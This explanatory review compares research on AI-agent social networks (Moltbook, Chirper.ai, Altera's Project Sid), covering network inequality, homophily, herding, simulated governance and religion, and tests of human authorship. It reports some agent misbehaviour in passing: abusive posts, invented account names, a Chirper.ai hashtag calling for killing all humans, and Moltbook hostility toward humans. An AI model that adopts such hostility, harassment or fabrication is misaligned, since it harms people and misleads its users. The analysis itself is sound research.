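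The agents that comment heavily are mostly not the popular ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.211 between agents' incoming and outgoing links. *Let There Be Claws* ranked agents separately as commenters and as recipients of comments, and the two top-20 lists had no agent in common.

The commenters also keep the network connected. Sodano and colleagues deleted agents from their data and measured how much of the largest connected group remained. Removing the 1% of agents that had commented on the most others left 75% of the group, while removing the 1% with the most incoming links left 98%.

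The 2023 simulation couldn't have produced the dominance of busy commenters, which is one of the clearest features of Moltbook's network. Every newcomer made exactly *m* links, so an agent could become a hub only if others chose it. The links were also two-way, so they couldn't be used to study reciprocity or to tell a popular agent from a busy one. If we ignored the direction of links on Moltbook, an account that comments on thousands of posts would look like the best-liked agent on the site.

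### Unequal agents and unequal posts

Studies of Moltbook often summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. The published figures range from 0.601 to 0.992, mostly because they measure different things.

| What the study counts | Gini | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written, per agent | 0.601 | *Let There Be Claws* |
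| Posts and comments written, per agent | 0.839 | Holtz |
| Posts and comments written, per agent | 0.861 | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Comments written, per agent | 0.926 | *Let There Be Claws* |
| Karma, per agent | 0.935 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Upvotes received, per agent | 0.992 | *Let There Be Claws* |

Inequality among agents can be high even if every post gets the same number of upvotes. If one agent writes 100 posts, 100 other agents write one post each, and every post gets one upvote, the Gini coefficient is 0 for posts but about 0.49 for agents, because the busy agent has half of all the upvotes. A figure for agents therefore reflects both how much they write and how well each post does, so it isn't comparable with a figure for posts on another site.

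The highest figure, 0.992, is a poor measure of what ordinary agents like. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes, and a single post had 886,840, almost five times the number of agents that posted or commented at any time up to October. Most of that post's votes must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or from accounts that voted repeatedly. *Let There Be Claws* recalculated the coefficient without the 16 most upvoted accounts, and it fell to 0.837. This is still very unequal, but it is in the same range as the figures for writing activity.

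### Threads, communities and the age of a post

Posts and communities on Moltbook also have heavy-tailed size distributions. In their October 2026 data, De Marzo and colleagues fitted exponents of 2.22 for comments per post (among posts with at least 100 comments), 1.54 for posts per submolt and 2.40 for subscribers per submolt. The two submolt fits exclude the five submolts that every new agent joins by default. Posting is more concentrated than subscribing. With each doubling in size, submolts become about three times rarer when measured by posts and about five times rarer when measured by subscribers. On Reddit, the exponent for subscribers is about 1.86, so very large communities are less rare there than on Moltbook.

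The power-law exponent for comments per post on Moltbook was about 2.0 in the launch phase, within the simulation's range of 1.93 ± 0.12. The match is a coincidence, because the simulation's exponent describes how many agents link to an agent, while Moltbook's describes how many comments a post gets. A pure power law also fitted comments per post only at launch. Over the full eight months, a lognormal distribution fits better, which means that the logarithms of the comment counts roughly follow a bell curve and the largest threads are rarer than a power law would predict. Anyone who studied only the first weeks could have mistaken the power law for a permanent feature of agent networks.

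A post's comment count also grows more slowly as the post ages. De Marzo and colleagues divided a post's total number of comments at time *t* by its total half an hour earlier, averaged this ratio over posts, and subtracted 1. The result, the average proportional growth per half hour, falls roughly as *t*^−1.23, so a ten-hour-old post grows at about a seventeenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Earlier research on Twitter found a decay close to 1/*t*, which would make it a tenth.

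This pattern persisted, unlike the power law for comments. The researchers took the posts from the 15th of each month from February to August and followed them for 30 days. In all seven groups, most posts received their last comment within a few hours, while a few stayed active for days. The decay measurements cover only threads with fewer than 100 comments, because the crawler might not have complete records of longer ones. The shorter threads make up more than 99% of posts but contain only about 38% of comments, so the largest threads may behave differently.

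The 2023 simulation did not predict this decay of attention, although a guess based on Twitter would have come fairly close. Newcomers in the simulation saw every agent in random order, regardless of when it had joined, and links never expired. In the version with visible counts and reshuffled names, older agents even had an advantage because they had had more time to collect links, whereas older posts on Moltbook are at a disadvantage.

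### Does popularity attract more popularity on Moltbook?

Heavy tails occur in many kinds of systems, so they don't show that Moltbook's agents favor what is already popular. If some owners set their agents to comment a thousand times more often than others do, the distribution of comments will be very unequal even if no agent pays attention to popularity.

De Marzo and colleagues attribute the regularities on Moltbook to agents following majorities and connecting more readily to popular content. They cite their own study of the wiki that agents took over in mid-2026, but its findings support a different explanation. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that recent visibility, not accumulated popularity, drew agents to a page, and that this effect alone could produce a heavy tail.

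Agents that started posting early on Moltbook received far more upvotes than later ones, as preferential attachment would predict. *Let There Be Claws* divided agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent and the latest 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. But the data ends after twelve days, so the latest group had little time to collect votes. Early agents also had less competition, and may have had more skilled owners or extra promotion from the site. The paper therefore calls the pattern only "consistent with" preferential attachment.

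There is some evidence against preferential attachment. Li and colleagues ranked agents each day by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to comments from prominent agents. The share held by the top agents fell sharply after the first few days, and the most prominent agents changed from day to day. The falling share is consistent with preferential attachment, because at μ = 1 a leader's links grow only with the square root of the network's size, so its share shrinks. The turnover is harder to explain, since early leaders should mostly stay ahead. However, even a popular agent will get few comments on a day when it posts nothing, and the data covers less than two weeks.

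Laboratory evidence shows that visible counts can influence newer models too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 168,480 agents across 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents also saw how many recommendations each song already had.

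With all 13 models, seeing the counts shifted agents' recommendations away from those of agents that chose independently. When the list was sorted by count, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for every model. The effect was generally weaker in more capable models, and GPT-5's choices differed from independent ones about as much as people's had in an earlier experiment with a sorted list. So the mechanism in the 2023 simulation was not unique to GPT-3.5, though agents choosing songs may behave differently from agents choosing whom to answer.

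No one has yet tested whether preferential attachment operates on Moltbook. The 2023 researchers compared snapshots of their network to see how an agent's chance of gaining a new link depended on how many it already had. Researchers could run much the same test on Moltbook, because its comments have timestamps and the October dataset is public. They would have to compare agents that joined at the same time and post equally often. Otherwise, early or busy agents would seem to benefit from their popularity when they had simply had more chances to attract comments.

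## Chirper.ai, the first public network of agents

Chirper.ai opened to the public in April 2023, almost three years before Moltbook, as an imitation of Twitter in which every account belonged to an agent. The agent's owner wrote only a short description of a character. The company's software filled in the profile, activated the agent, chose which posts to show it and picked the language model that made its decisions.

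Chirper.ai was not much smaller than Moltbook if we count only active agents. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* gives Chirper.ai about 65,000 agents and Moltbook fewer than 39,000 active authors, though it describes Moltbook as several orders of magnitude larger. By October 2026, 184,909 agents had posted or commented on Moltbook, less than three times Chirper.ai's total.

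### One scaffold for every agent

*Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the scaffold worked in the site's first month. When the scaffold activated an agent, it added the most relevant parts of the agent's character description, past posts and past actions to the model's prompt. The model could then write a post, search the internet, look up trending posts or read posts by agents it followed. Next, the scaffold gave the agent a feed of 20 posts drawn at random from a pool of up to 50, with ten each from the agent's searches, posts that mentioned it, agents it followed, popular posts and the whole site. The agent picked one to three posts and, for each, chose whether to like or dislike it, follow or unfollow its author, or mention the author in a new post.

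Every agent on Chirper.ai had the same kind of memory. In this respect the network was closer to Smallville than to Moltbook, where some agents remember earlier conversations and others don't. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) adds that the software kept a short summary of past encounters, so an agent could recall whether its earlier dealings with another agent had gone well.

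Chirper.ai lies between a sandbox and an open network. Thousands of strangers wrote the characters, as on Moltbook, but one company controlled everything else, as in a sandbox. Owners could not bring their own software or choose a model. Researchers could read the character descriptions, which gave them some idea of which behavior an owner had seeded, whereas owners' instructions on Moltbook are private.

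Owners may have had more influence later. Fadaei and colleagues, like He and colleagues, write that owners could only watch, but *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that let owners tell an agent to comment on a particular post.

The company also changed the models. In May 2023, its developers told Li, Yang and Zhao that the site ran on ChatGPT, which then meant GPT-3.5 (*Are you in a Masquerade?*, 2023). Fadaei and colleagues report that the site switched from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023 and moved toward Google's Gemini some time after April 2024. They also name Claude 3.7 as the main model from May 2023 to April 2024, but this must be a mistake, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025.

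*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) is the fifth study of the site's agents as a group. Only two of the five appeared before 2025, and two appeared just after Moltbook opened in January 2026.

| Study | Published | Agents analyzed | Period | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Yang and Zhao | July 2023 | 36,762 | April–June 2023 | GPT-3.5 |
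| He and colleagues | December 2024 | 33,299 | First 28 days | GPT-3.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | April 2025 | 65,856 | Not given | Open-source |
| Hashemi and Macy | February 2026 | About 32,000 | April 2023–May 2024 | GPT-3.5, then open-source |
| Fadaei and colleagues | February 2026 | 20,080 | May 2023–April 2024 | GPT-3.5, then open-source |

### What researchers knew before 2025

The 2023 study found that agents repeated themselves more than people did. Li, Yang and Zhao collected 544,619 posts, along with the full histories of 32,232 accounts, and compared them with posts by people and by older, rule-based bots on Twitter. They used embeddings to measure how similar each account's posts were to one another. The average similarity was 0.453 for agents on Chirper.ai, 0.321 for people and 0.305 for the older bots.

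Agents also kept posting about topics from their own profiles. When five keywords were extracted from each post and each profile, 58% of the agents' posts shared at least one keyword with the profile, compared with 10% for people and 33% for the older bots. This is unsurprising, since the scaffold gave the model its character description again every time it acted.

The agents paid little attention to the news. When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in Russia in June 2023, daily Twitter posts about Russia rose from about 0.5 million to nearly 3.5 million. On Chirper.ai, they stayed at around 110 a day, even though the agents could search the internet. This is only one topic, so it's weak evidence about news in general.

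Another early study, Luo's *Analyzing Character and Consciousness in AI-Generated Social Content* (2023), tested agents one at a time. In one test, an agent had to respond to a user who felt nervous. It met four of five criteria, including empathy, but failed because its answer wasn't personal enough. Tests like this have little bearing on how agents behave in groups.

He and colleagues studied *homophily*, the tendency to form links with similar others. They chose it because it is common among people, and they expected agents to have picked it up from human text. The company gave them records of 312,969 interactions from the first 28 days. They counted agents as connected if they had followed, liked, disliked or mentioned each other, then used an algorithm to look for communities, groups with many connections inside and few to the outside.

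By the end of the second week, the agents had formed three communities that closely matched their languages. The researchers measured this separation with *assortativity*, which is 0 if agents connect regardless of language and 1 if they connect only with agents who share their language. Between English-speaking and Chinese-speaking agents, it rose from 0.01 on day 7 to 0.67 on day 14.

An increase this sudden may have come from a change to the site rather than from the agents. Li, Yang and Zhao report that the site had separate channels for different languages and that the company opened some of them during the study. If a Chinese channel opened in the second week, agents would have split by language even without preferring others who used their own. Neither study gives the channel's opening date, so this is only a guess.

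Among the 17,746 agents that wrote mostly in English, homophily was very weak. Agents' posts were slightly more like those of their own community than like those of English-speaking agents in general. But the correlation between how similar two agents' posts were and how often they interacted was never stronger than 0.024, so similarity in content accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in how often agents interacted.

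The feed could have produced a correlation this small by itself. An agent playing a chef would probably search for posts about food, and the scaffold would put those posts in its feed. Even if the agent picked among them at random, it would interact mostly with other agents that wrote about food. Hashemi and Macy make the related objection that counting likes, dislikes and comments biases the result toward homophily.

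He and colleagues also missed a chance to foresee an unusual feature of Moltbook, that its agents almost never downvote. Chirper.ai's agents could dislike posts, but the researchers counted dislikes as interactions, just like likes, so their results don't show how often agents used them.

### Choosing similar agents or becoming similar

Two agents that follow each other may write alike because they were similar from the start, which researchers call selection, or because they influenced each other later. The two studies from 2026 try to separate these explanations.

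Hashemi and Macy compared agents' posts at the time one agent followed another. On average, the follower's posts were 1.91 times as similar to those of agents it followed as to those of agents it didn't. They write that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents, but the number is a ratio of similarities, not of probabilities.

Agents on Chirper.ai showed weaker homophily than people for the two traits that could be compared. Assortativity by political leaning was 0.13 on Chirper.ai and 0.58 in a human network. For toxic posting, it was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Someone who expected agents to sort themselves as people do would have been right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

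Hashemi and Macy found that connected agents became about six times as similar over a year. The same happened among agents whose owners had given them no description. Hashemi and Macy consider these results consistent with influence between agents, but not proof of it.

A change of models could also explain why connected agents grew more similar. The data covers 13 months, so only pairs that connected in the first few weeks can have been connected for a year, and that year ended in spring 2024. The company changed models during that year. If the new models wrote more uniformly, all agents would have become more alike, whether or not they were connected. Ruling this out would require checking whether unconnected pairs also grew more similar over the same months.

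Fadaei and colleagues handle this problem better. They combined each agent's posts from a given week and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate the language from 0 for stereotypically masculine to 100 for stereotypically feminine. In a test on 1,000 Twitter users, the model identified the user's gender correctly 84% of the time. Agents' scores varied from week to week, but agents consistently followed others with similar scores, and this pattern didn't appear in randomized versions of the network.

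To measure selection, the researchers looked at which new follows appeared each week. In the first eight weeks, a difference in scores of one standard deviation lowered the odds of a follow by 17.5%. In the next eight weeks there was no clear effect, and from week 17 to week 32 agents were slightly more likely to follow others with different scores. The researchers think similarity became less important as the network filled up. But the effect disappeared between late June and late August 2023, when the company also switched to open-source models, so the tendency to follow similar characters may have been specific to GPT-3.5.

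To measure influence, Fadaei and colleagues estimated how much an agent's score changed after a week in which the agents it followed scored high or low:

change in score = *φ* × own score last week + *γ* × average score of followed agents last week + agent effect + week effect

The agent effect removes lasting differences between agents, and the week effect removes anything that shifted all agents equally, such as a new model. If agents move toward those they follow, *γ* is positive.

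An agent and those it follows might still change together for some other reason. The researchers therefore also estimated *γ* using only the part of the followed agents' scores that could be predicted from agents two steps away, which the followed agents follow but the first agent does not. This works if the more distant agents can affect the first agent only through the ones in between. That assumption is questionable, since a popular topic could reach all of these agents at once.

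There was no reliable sign of influence in the first 32 weeks. Between weeks 33 and 48, *γ* was 0.02 to 0.05 in the simple version and 0.07 to 0.25 in the second version. All variables are in standard deviations, so these are modest effects.

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* found that long-term members of a submolt on Moltbook didn't grow more alike, but it covered only about 14 weeks. On Chirper.ai, that would have been too short to find any influence, so the Moltbook result may not rule it out. Moltbook's public data reached its 36th week in October 2026, so researchers can now test a longer period, though few of the original agents are still active.

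The sites are more alike in selection, since Moltbook's newcomers already resembled the submolts they chose. But Moltbook's agents don't keep to their own communities as much as people do on Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, which compares five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, reports that 33.8% of authors overlapped between communities on Moltbook, compared with 0.5% on Reddit. Part of this gap probably comes from Reddit's size, since a random user there is unlikely to post in any two particular communities.

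### Follows, abuse and invented accounts

Agents on Chirper.ai returned far more links than agents on Moltbook. Hashemi and Macy found that 42.8% of follows on Chirper.ai were mutual, which is in the normal range for human networks, while studies of Moltbook found that agents returned between 2.9% and 19.7% of links. But the Moltbook figures count comments and replies, and following an agent back takes much less effort than answering it. The Moltbook figures also come from that network's first weeks, whereas the share of mutual follows on Chirper.ai grew during its first year.

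The distribution of follows also changed. At first it was close to a power law, as in the 2023 simulation by De Marzo and colleagues. Fadaei and colleagues found that by the end of the first year it had a broad peak in the middle and fewer very popular agents than a power law predicts. Hashemi and Macy likewise found unusually many agents with 10 to 25 followers. They looked for a cause in the site's rules, deleted accounts and programmed bots but found none. Comments per post on Moltbook also fit a power law only at first.

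Chirper.ai's network did not depend on its popular agents to stay connected. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Mastodon, a Twitter-like network of people, using the *clustering coefficient*, which measures how often two neighbors of the same account are also connected to each other. The coefficient was 0.095 on Chirper.ai and 0.149 on Mastodon. Removing the most central 5% of accounts lowered it to 0.060 on Chirper.ai and 0.001 on Mastodon. Removing the agents with the most incoming links also did little damage to Moltbook's network, although the Moltbook study measured the size of the largest connected group instead.

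Abusive posts attracted abusive replies on both Chirper.ai and Moltbook, much as they do among people. On Chirper.ai, an average of 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. The Moltbook study used a different classifier, so only the direction of the effect can be compared, not its size.

Zhu and colleagues could read the descriptions, so they also checked whether owners had asked for abuse. Of 55,928 agents with inoffensive descriptions, 31% posted something abusive at least once, and these agents wrote 44% of all the harassing posts and comments. Much of the harassment therefore didn't come from the character descriptions, though owners who directed their agents' comments may have caused some of it.

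The studies differ on how common toxic agents were. Li, Yang and Zhao classified more than 99% of accounts as benign in spring 2023, while Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of agents had written at least one toxic post by May 2024. Agents had more chances to write one over a longer period, and the open-source models may also have been less restrained than ChatGPT.

Agents on Chirper.ai often addressed accounts that didn't exist. Almost a third of posts and comments mentioned another account, compared with 3% on Mastodon. Zhu and colleagues checked the mentioned accounts that were missing from their data and found that 99.83% did not exist. Their summary wrongly applies this percentage to all mentions, including those of accounts already in their data. Some of the apparently invented names were real ones run together with the next word in Chinese or Japanese. When researchers asked Moltbook's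 agents for notable users or posts, the agents rarely referred to real ones either.

Agents on Chirper.ai also wrote about their relationship with humans. Hashemi and Macy counted 1,833 agents that used a hashtag for AI rights and 91 that used one calling for killing all humans. The first hashtag appeared in April 2023 and the second a month later. These posts were public in 2023, three years before similar posts on Moltbook surprised many people.

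### A better guide than the simulations?

Only the two Chirper.ai studies from before 2025 can count as foresight here. The paper by He and colleagues came out on 31 December 2024, so it just qualifies. Homophily was partly foreseen. Moltbook's newcomers choose submolts that match their posts, but anyone familiar with Reddit could have predicted this too, and the overlap between communities suggests that agents sort themselves less strictly than people.

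Repetition is a more useful prediction, because agents differ from people in how much they repeat themselves. I count it as partly foreseen. Moltbook also had many duplicate messages, but these were often templates that several agents shared, whereas Li, Yang and Zhao measured how much each agent repeated itself.

The study by Zhu and colleagues was available nine months before Moltbook opened, and it would have prepared a reader for invented accounts and for abuse that attracts more abuse. The results on mutual follows and gradual influence came too late to help, and might have misled people if they had come earlier, because they suggest a more sociable network than Moltbook turned out to be. Chirper.ai was therefore a better guide than Smallville to what agents write, but not clearly to whether they form relationships.

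The common scaffold is a more likely explanation than open membership for why Chirper.ai seems more sociable than Moltbook, since anyone could add an agent to either site. The scaffold showed agents the posts that mentioned them, prompted them to decide whether to follow the author, and included their past encounters, which made it easier to return a follow. Many Moltbook agents had only a checklist and perhaps no memory of earlier visits.

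But the sites also use different models, and agent owners on Moltbook can run any software, including scripts that comment on thousands of posts. Researchers could narrow down the explanation by using the 6.3 million Chirper.ai comments that Zhu and colleagues collected to calculate how often agents there answered each other's comments. If that share were as low as on Moltbook, most of the apparent difference would come from comparing follows with replies, and the scaffold would explain little of it.

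## Religion and government in Project Sid and on Moltbook

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes simulated agents that had laws and a religion, unlike those in Smallville and on Chirper.ai. Altera ran groups of agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools, to see whether the agents would take up different jobs, obey shared rules and spread a religion. Just over a year later, agents on Moltbook were writing about governance and prophets within days of its launch, as Project Sid seemed to have predicted.

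Altera's *What is Project Sid?* says the company's mission is to build "digital humans", which Altera believes also means building societies of agents. Project Sid's results can therefore count as predictions about agents if the agents produced them without being told to.

### How Altera's agents worked

Altera wanted agents that could talk while they dug, so its scaffold, PIANO, runs about ten modules at the same time. They handle memory, goals, speech, physical actions and other functions, and all read and update one shared record of the agent's state.

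Modules that run separately can contradict each other. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, Abby's speech module might answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he doesn't have. To prevent this, a module called the cognitive controller gets a filtered version of the shared record, makes one decision and sends it to the other modules to guide both what Abby says and what she does.

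A social module tracks what other agents seem to want and feel. Altera tested it with 50 agents that had different personalities and could do as they liked for four hours. Agents' impressions of each other matched the assigned personalities fairly well. When Altera removed the module, the slope of the relationship between impressions and personalities fell by more than half. The agents ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Older models did much worse at gathering items in the game.

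### Jobs and taxes

To study division of labor, Altera put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality, the same memories of where the farm and forest were, and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent saw what the others were doing and chose a subgoal. Altera later used GPT-4o to assign each agent a job title based on its subgoals, taken five at a time.

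The agents took on jobs such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their jobs, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences. When Altera changed the shared goal to creating a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists, and an artistic village had curators.

Altera didn't assign any jobs, so this is the least seeded result in the report. The prompt told agents to keep their current subgoal until they had achieved it, which favors lasting jobs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents without the social module kept changing jobs and tended to choose the same ones as each other. The job titles are somewhat arbitrary. Altera admits that one "engineer", which spent its time planning an automated farm, could equally be called a farmer.

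The tax experiment had 29 agents: 25 voters, three influencers and an election manager. Altera wrote a constitution that told the voters to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest each time they got a signal, which came every two minutes. Five minutes into each 20-minute run, the manager collected opinions on the constitution, drafted amendments and held a vote. The amended constitution took effect halfway through the run. The influencers campaigned against taxes in some runs and for them in others.

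Before the vote, the agents paid about 20% in tax, though Altera had included no police. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote lowered the rate to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. Altera ran each condition four times and added a control in which the constitution stayed the same whatever the agents said about it, and payments there did not change. This is good evidence that agents follow a written rule and respond to changes in it, not just to the campaign.

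It is much weaker evidence that agents would govern themselves. Altera supplied the law, the voting procedure and the campaigners. It even told one anti-tax influencer in its instructions that the rate should be around 5–10%, the exact range in the new law. Influencers could also send their opinions to the election manager, so the number may have come straight from them rather than from voters they had persuaded. Since every run had influencers, we don't know whether the voters would have changed the law without them.

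### Memes and the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster

Altera studied culture in a single two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents. About 200 agents started in six towns and the rest in the countryside. Altera also ran simulations with more than 1,000 agents, the figure people usually quote, but these overloaded the game server and some agents stopped responding at times. Altera's report gives no results for these larger simulations.

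In one town, Altera placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. Altera told the priests in their instructions that they "cannot help but continue to invite others". It counted an agent as a direct convert if it ever said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts rose steadily and had not leveled off after two hours.

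This count is weak evidence of belief. An agent that told a priest it would never become a Pastafarian would count as a direct convert, and an agent that cooked spaghetti would count as an indirect one. The total also couldn't fall, because a convert stayed a convert even if it never mentioned the religion again. The result mainly shows that the priests' words kept reaching new agents.

To find memes, Altera had a language model summarize the agents' goals and list common themes, then counted how often each theme came up. Agents in the town of Woodhaven often talked about the environment, while agents in Clearwater liked pranks. Towns also produced more memes per agent than the countryside did. Altera ran the simulation only once, so the differences between towns could just reflect the personalities of the agents who started in each one.

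Altera describes the memes as spontaneous, unlike the planted religion, but the first two on its list are the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings. Another, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is a mistake in which agents relied too much on one material.

The report says that Altera's agents can operate within existing institutions but can't show how democracy or money would emerge from nothing, because the models had already learned about both from human text. Project Sid therefore predicted that agents would follow rules and repeat a religion that someone gave them, not that they would invent either.

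### Counting institutions by keyword

Zhang and colleagues made the bolder claim that Moltbook's agents spontaneously developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organized religion within three to five days. To measure this, they searched the posts and comments from the first nine days for keywords in ten categories. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance, 99,379 of the economy, 46,965 of tribal identity and 19,988 of religion. If each post or comment counts at most once, about a fifth of them mentioned governance.

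A keyword search can find talk about institutions but can't show that the institutions exist. A post that summarizes news about AI regulation or jokes about founding a republic may count toward governance even if no agent governs anything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* has a similar limitation. It sorted the titles of 106,136 English posts into 150 clusters and found that community coordination was one of six main themes, but a title only shows what a post is about.

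Zhang and colleagues also describe three phases. In the first two days, 47 to 67% of posts used the language of tribal identity. Posts about governance and the economy became more common on days three and four. In the third phase, from day five on, which the researchers call a "stable society", governance made up 33% of posts and the economy 37%. But newcomers introduce themselves, so a new site will have a lot of talk about identity. Nearly all the agents in the archive first appeared after day three, so the phases mostly involve different agents. If the researchers count from 28 January, the "stable society" also began on the day the breach took the site offline.

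The most famous religion on Moltbook was Crustafarianism, which had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb and a doctrine that consciousness is a kind of molting. It offered agents hope of life after death through backups of their personality files. In the first nine days it had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 500 agents. Zhang and colleagues found 50 submolts about religion, but 47% of all submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation, so the number of submolts is weak evidence of organized activity.

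To show that an institution had an effect, researchers would have to find a change in what agents do. Project Sid's control, in which the constitution stayed unchanged, is a good model. On Moltbook, researchers could compare a submolt's posts before and after it adopts a rule with posts in a similar submolt that has no rule of that kind. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes a suitable case, a submolt for builders whose manifesto bans metaphysics. If the ban worked, philosophical posts would become rarer there, and agents that kept writing them might get complaints or downvotes. For a religion to have had an effect, its members would have to act differently from similar agents that never joined, for example by answering each other more often. Zhang and colleagues report no test of this kind.

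### Did people write the posts?

Even the talk about institutions may have come from people. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents had about 17,000 owners, and that the site didn't check whether an agent was a program, so a person could post as one by sending a simple web request. The exposed database also contained the keys to every agent's account, and Wiz's researchers edited a post without logging in. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person.

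The number of owners is weaker evidence of human writing than it looks. Zhang and colleagues' archive has 27,269 agents, fewer than two per owner on average, and someone who ran dozens of agents would struggle to write all their posts. The count shows that relatively few people were responsible for the accounts, but not how the accounts produced their text.

Li tried to separate agents that post by themselves from agents that people prompt. The idea is that a heartbeat should leave a regular rhythm, while people prompt their agents whenever they feel like it. For each agent, Li took the gaps between consecutive posts and calculated the coefficient of variation:

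coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

If an agent posts every four hours, give or take one hour, the value is about 0.25. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous, agents above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. Li excluded comments because agents often write them in response to something. Only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had the minimum of five posts needed to be classified. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

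Li then looked for the first post about each of six viral topics and checked how regularly its author posted. Li also compared each topic's share of posts before the outage and after the restart, reasoning that content dependent on people would disappear when they had to reconnect their agents.

| Topic | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
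| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six started with a clearly autonomous agent. Li concludes that the consciousness claims, religions and manifestos in the headlines were probably performances by people using agents as intermediaries.

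### Problems with the timing test

An agent can be fully automatic and still post irregularly. Lewis lists several reasons, including replies to mentions, posting limits, a closed laptop or an owner who has run out of credit with a model provider. Agents can also wake up and decide not to post. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the gap between posts averages 1/*p* wake-ups with a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). To score below 0.5, the agent must post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts on half of them would typically score 0.71, which Li counts as ambiguous.

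The 44-hour outage, when nobody could post, is a more serious problem. Li removed gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the outage and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced. If Li left the gap in, the test would misclassify most agents that posted regularly before and after the outage.

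Li's results for shorter periods suggest this matters. In the week after the restart, 39 to 48% of agents were autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the whole two weeks. However, only 9.2% were autonomous in the days just before the outage, when this error couldn't have occurred. Owners were probably prompting their agents often in that period, or at least still changing their settings.

The outage may also have distorted Li's main check on the method. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as a sign that people returned first. But an agent that was active before the outage and came back quickly has a 44-hour gap in its record, which would make it look irregular anyway. Every owner had to reconnect by hand, so an early return doesn't show that the owner was writing the posts.

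Li's other checks give little support for using timing to measure human involvement. Irregular agents were no more likely to use promotional language or forced statements about being an AI, and their owners' profiles were no different. Li argues that timing and content capture different kinds of human involvement, but the results would be the same if timing didn't measure human involvement at all. Li had no posts of known origin to test this on.

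Some of the verdicts on individual topics are weaker than others. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions and needed no effort from owners, but its share of posts fell more than Crustafarianism's did. A large fall therefore doesn't show that people started a topic, and the verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on such a fall. Crustafarianism has an irregular first author and a founding post that announced "63 Prophet seats remain." Li considers such absurd humor typical of a person, but language models can easily write it too.

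Li traces the talk of consciousness to a 28 January post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. An agent called Dominus apparently wrote it, since Lewis mentions a post by Dominus on the same theme from around that time. On the night of 28 January, Dominus published two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second 601 characters long. Nobody types that fast, so a program was clearly posting for this supposedly human-influenced account, though its owner may still have told it what to write about.

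### A few accounts make most of the claims about "we agents"

By spring, Moltbook was smaller and most of the press had stopped covering it, which makes this a better period for studying whether agents share an identity. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied whether news about AI leads agents to write about themselves as a group. Their study covered 15 days from 19 April, when 3,479 accounts wrote 202,213 posts.

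They defined a strong identity claim as a post that speaks for AI agents as a category and does at least two more things, such as saying that agents share a situation, distinguishing them from humans or AI companies, or saying what agents are owed or threatened by. A language model, Qwen3.5, applied this definition to 1,362 posts in the main comparison. Strong claims appeared in 3.0% of posts that weren't about the news, 4.3% of posts about security threats, 5.8% of posts about new AI achievements and 11.9% of posts about laws and court rulings.

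The apparent tendency of agents to speak up as a group in response to legal news came largely from one account, which wrote 46% of the strong claims about such news. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for differences between authors. Only 26 of 227 authors made any strong claim, and five of them made 62% of the total. Cha and Kim compare these accounts to "frame entrepreneurs", a sociological term for the few activists who persuade others to see an event as a threat or an injustice to their group. The comparison is loose, since strong claims got no more comments than other posts on the same kind of news.

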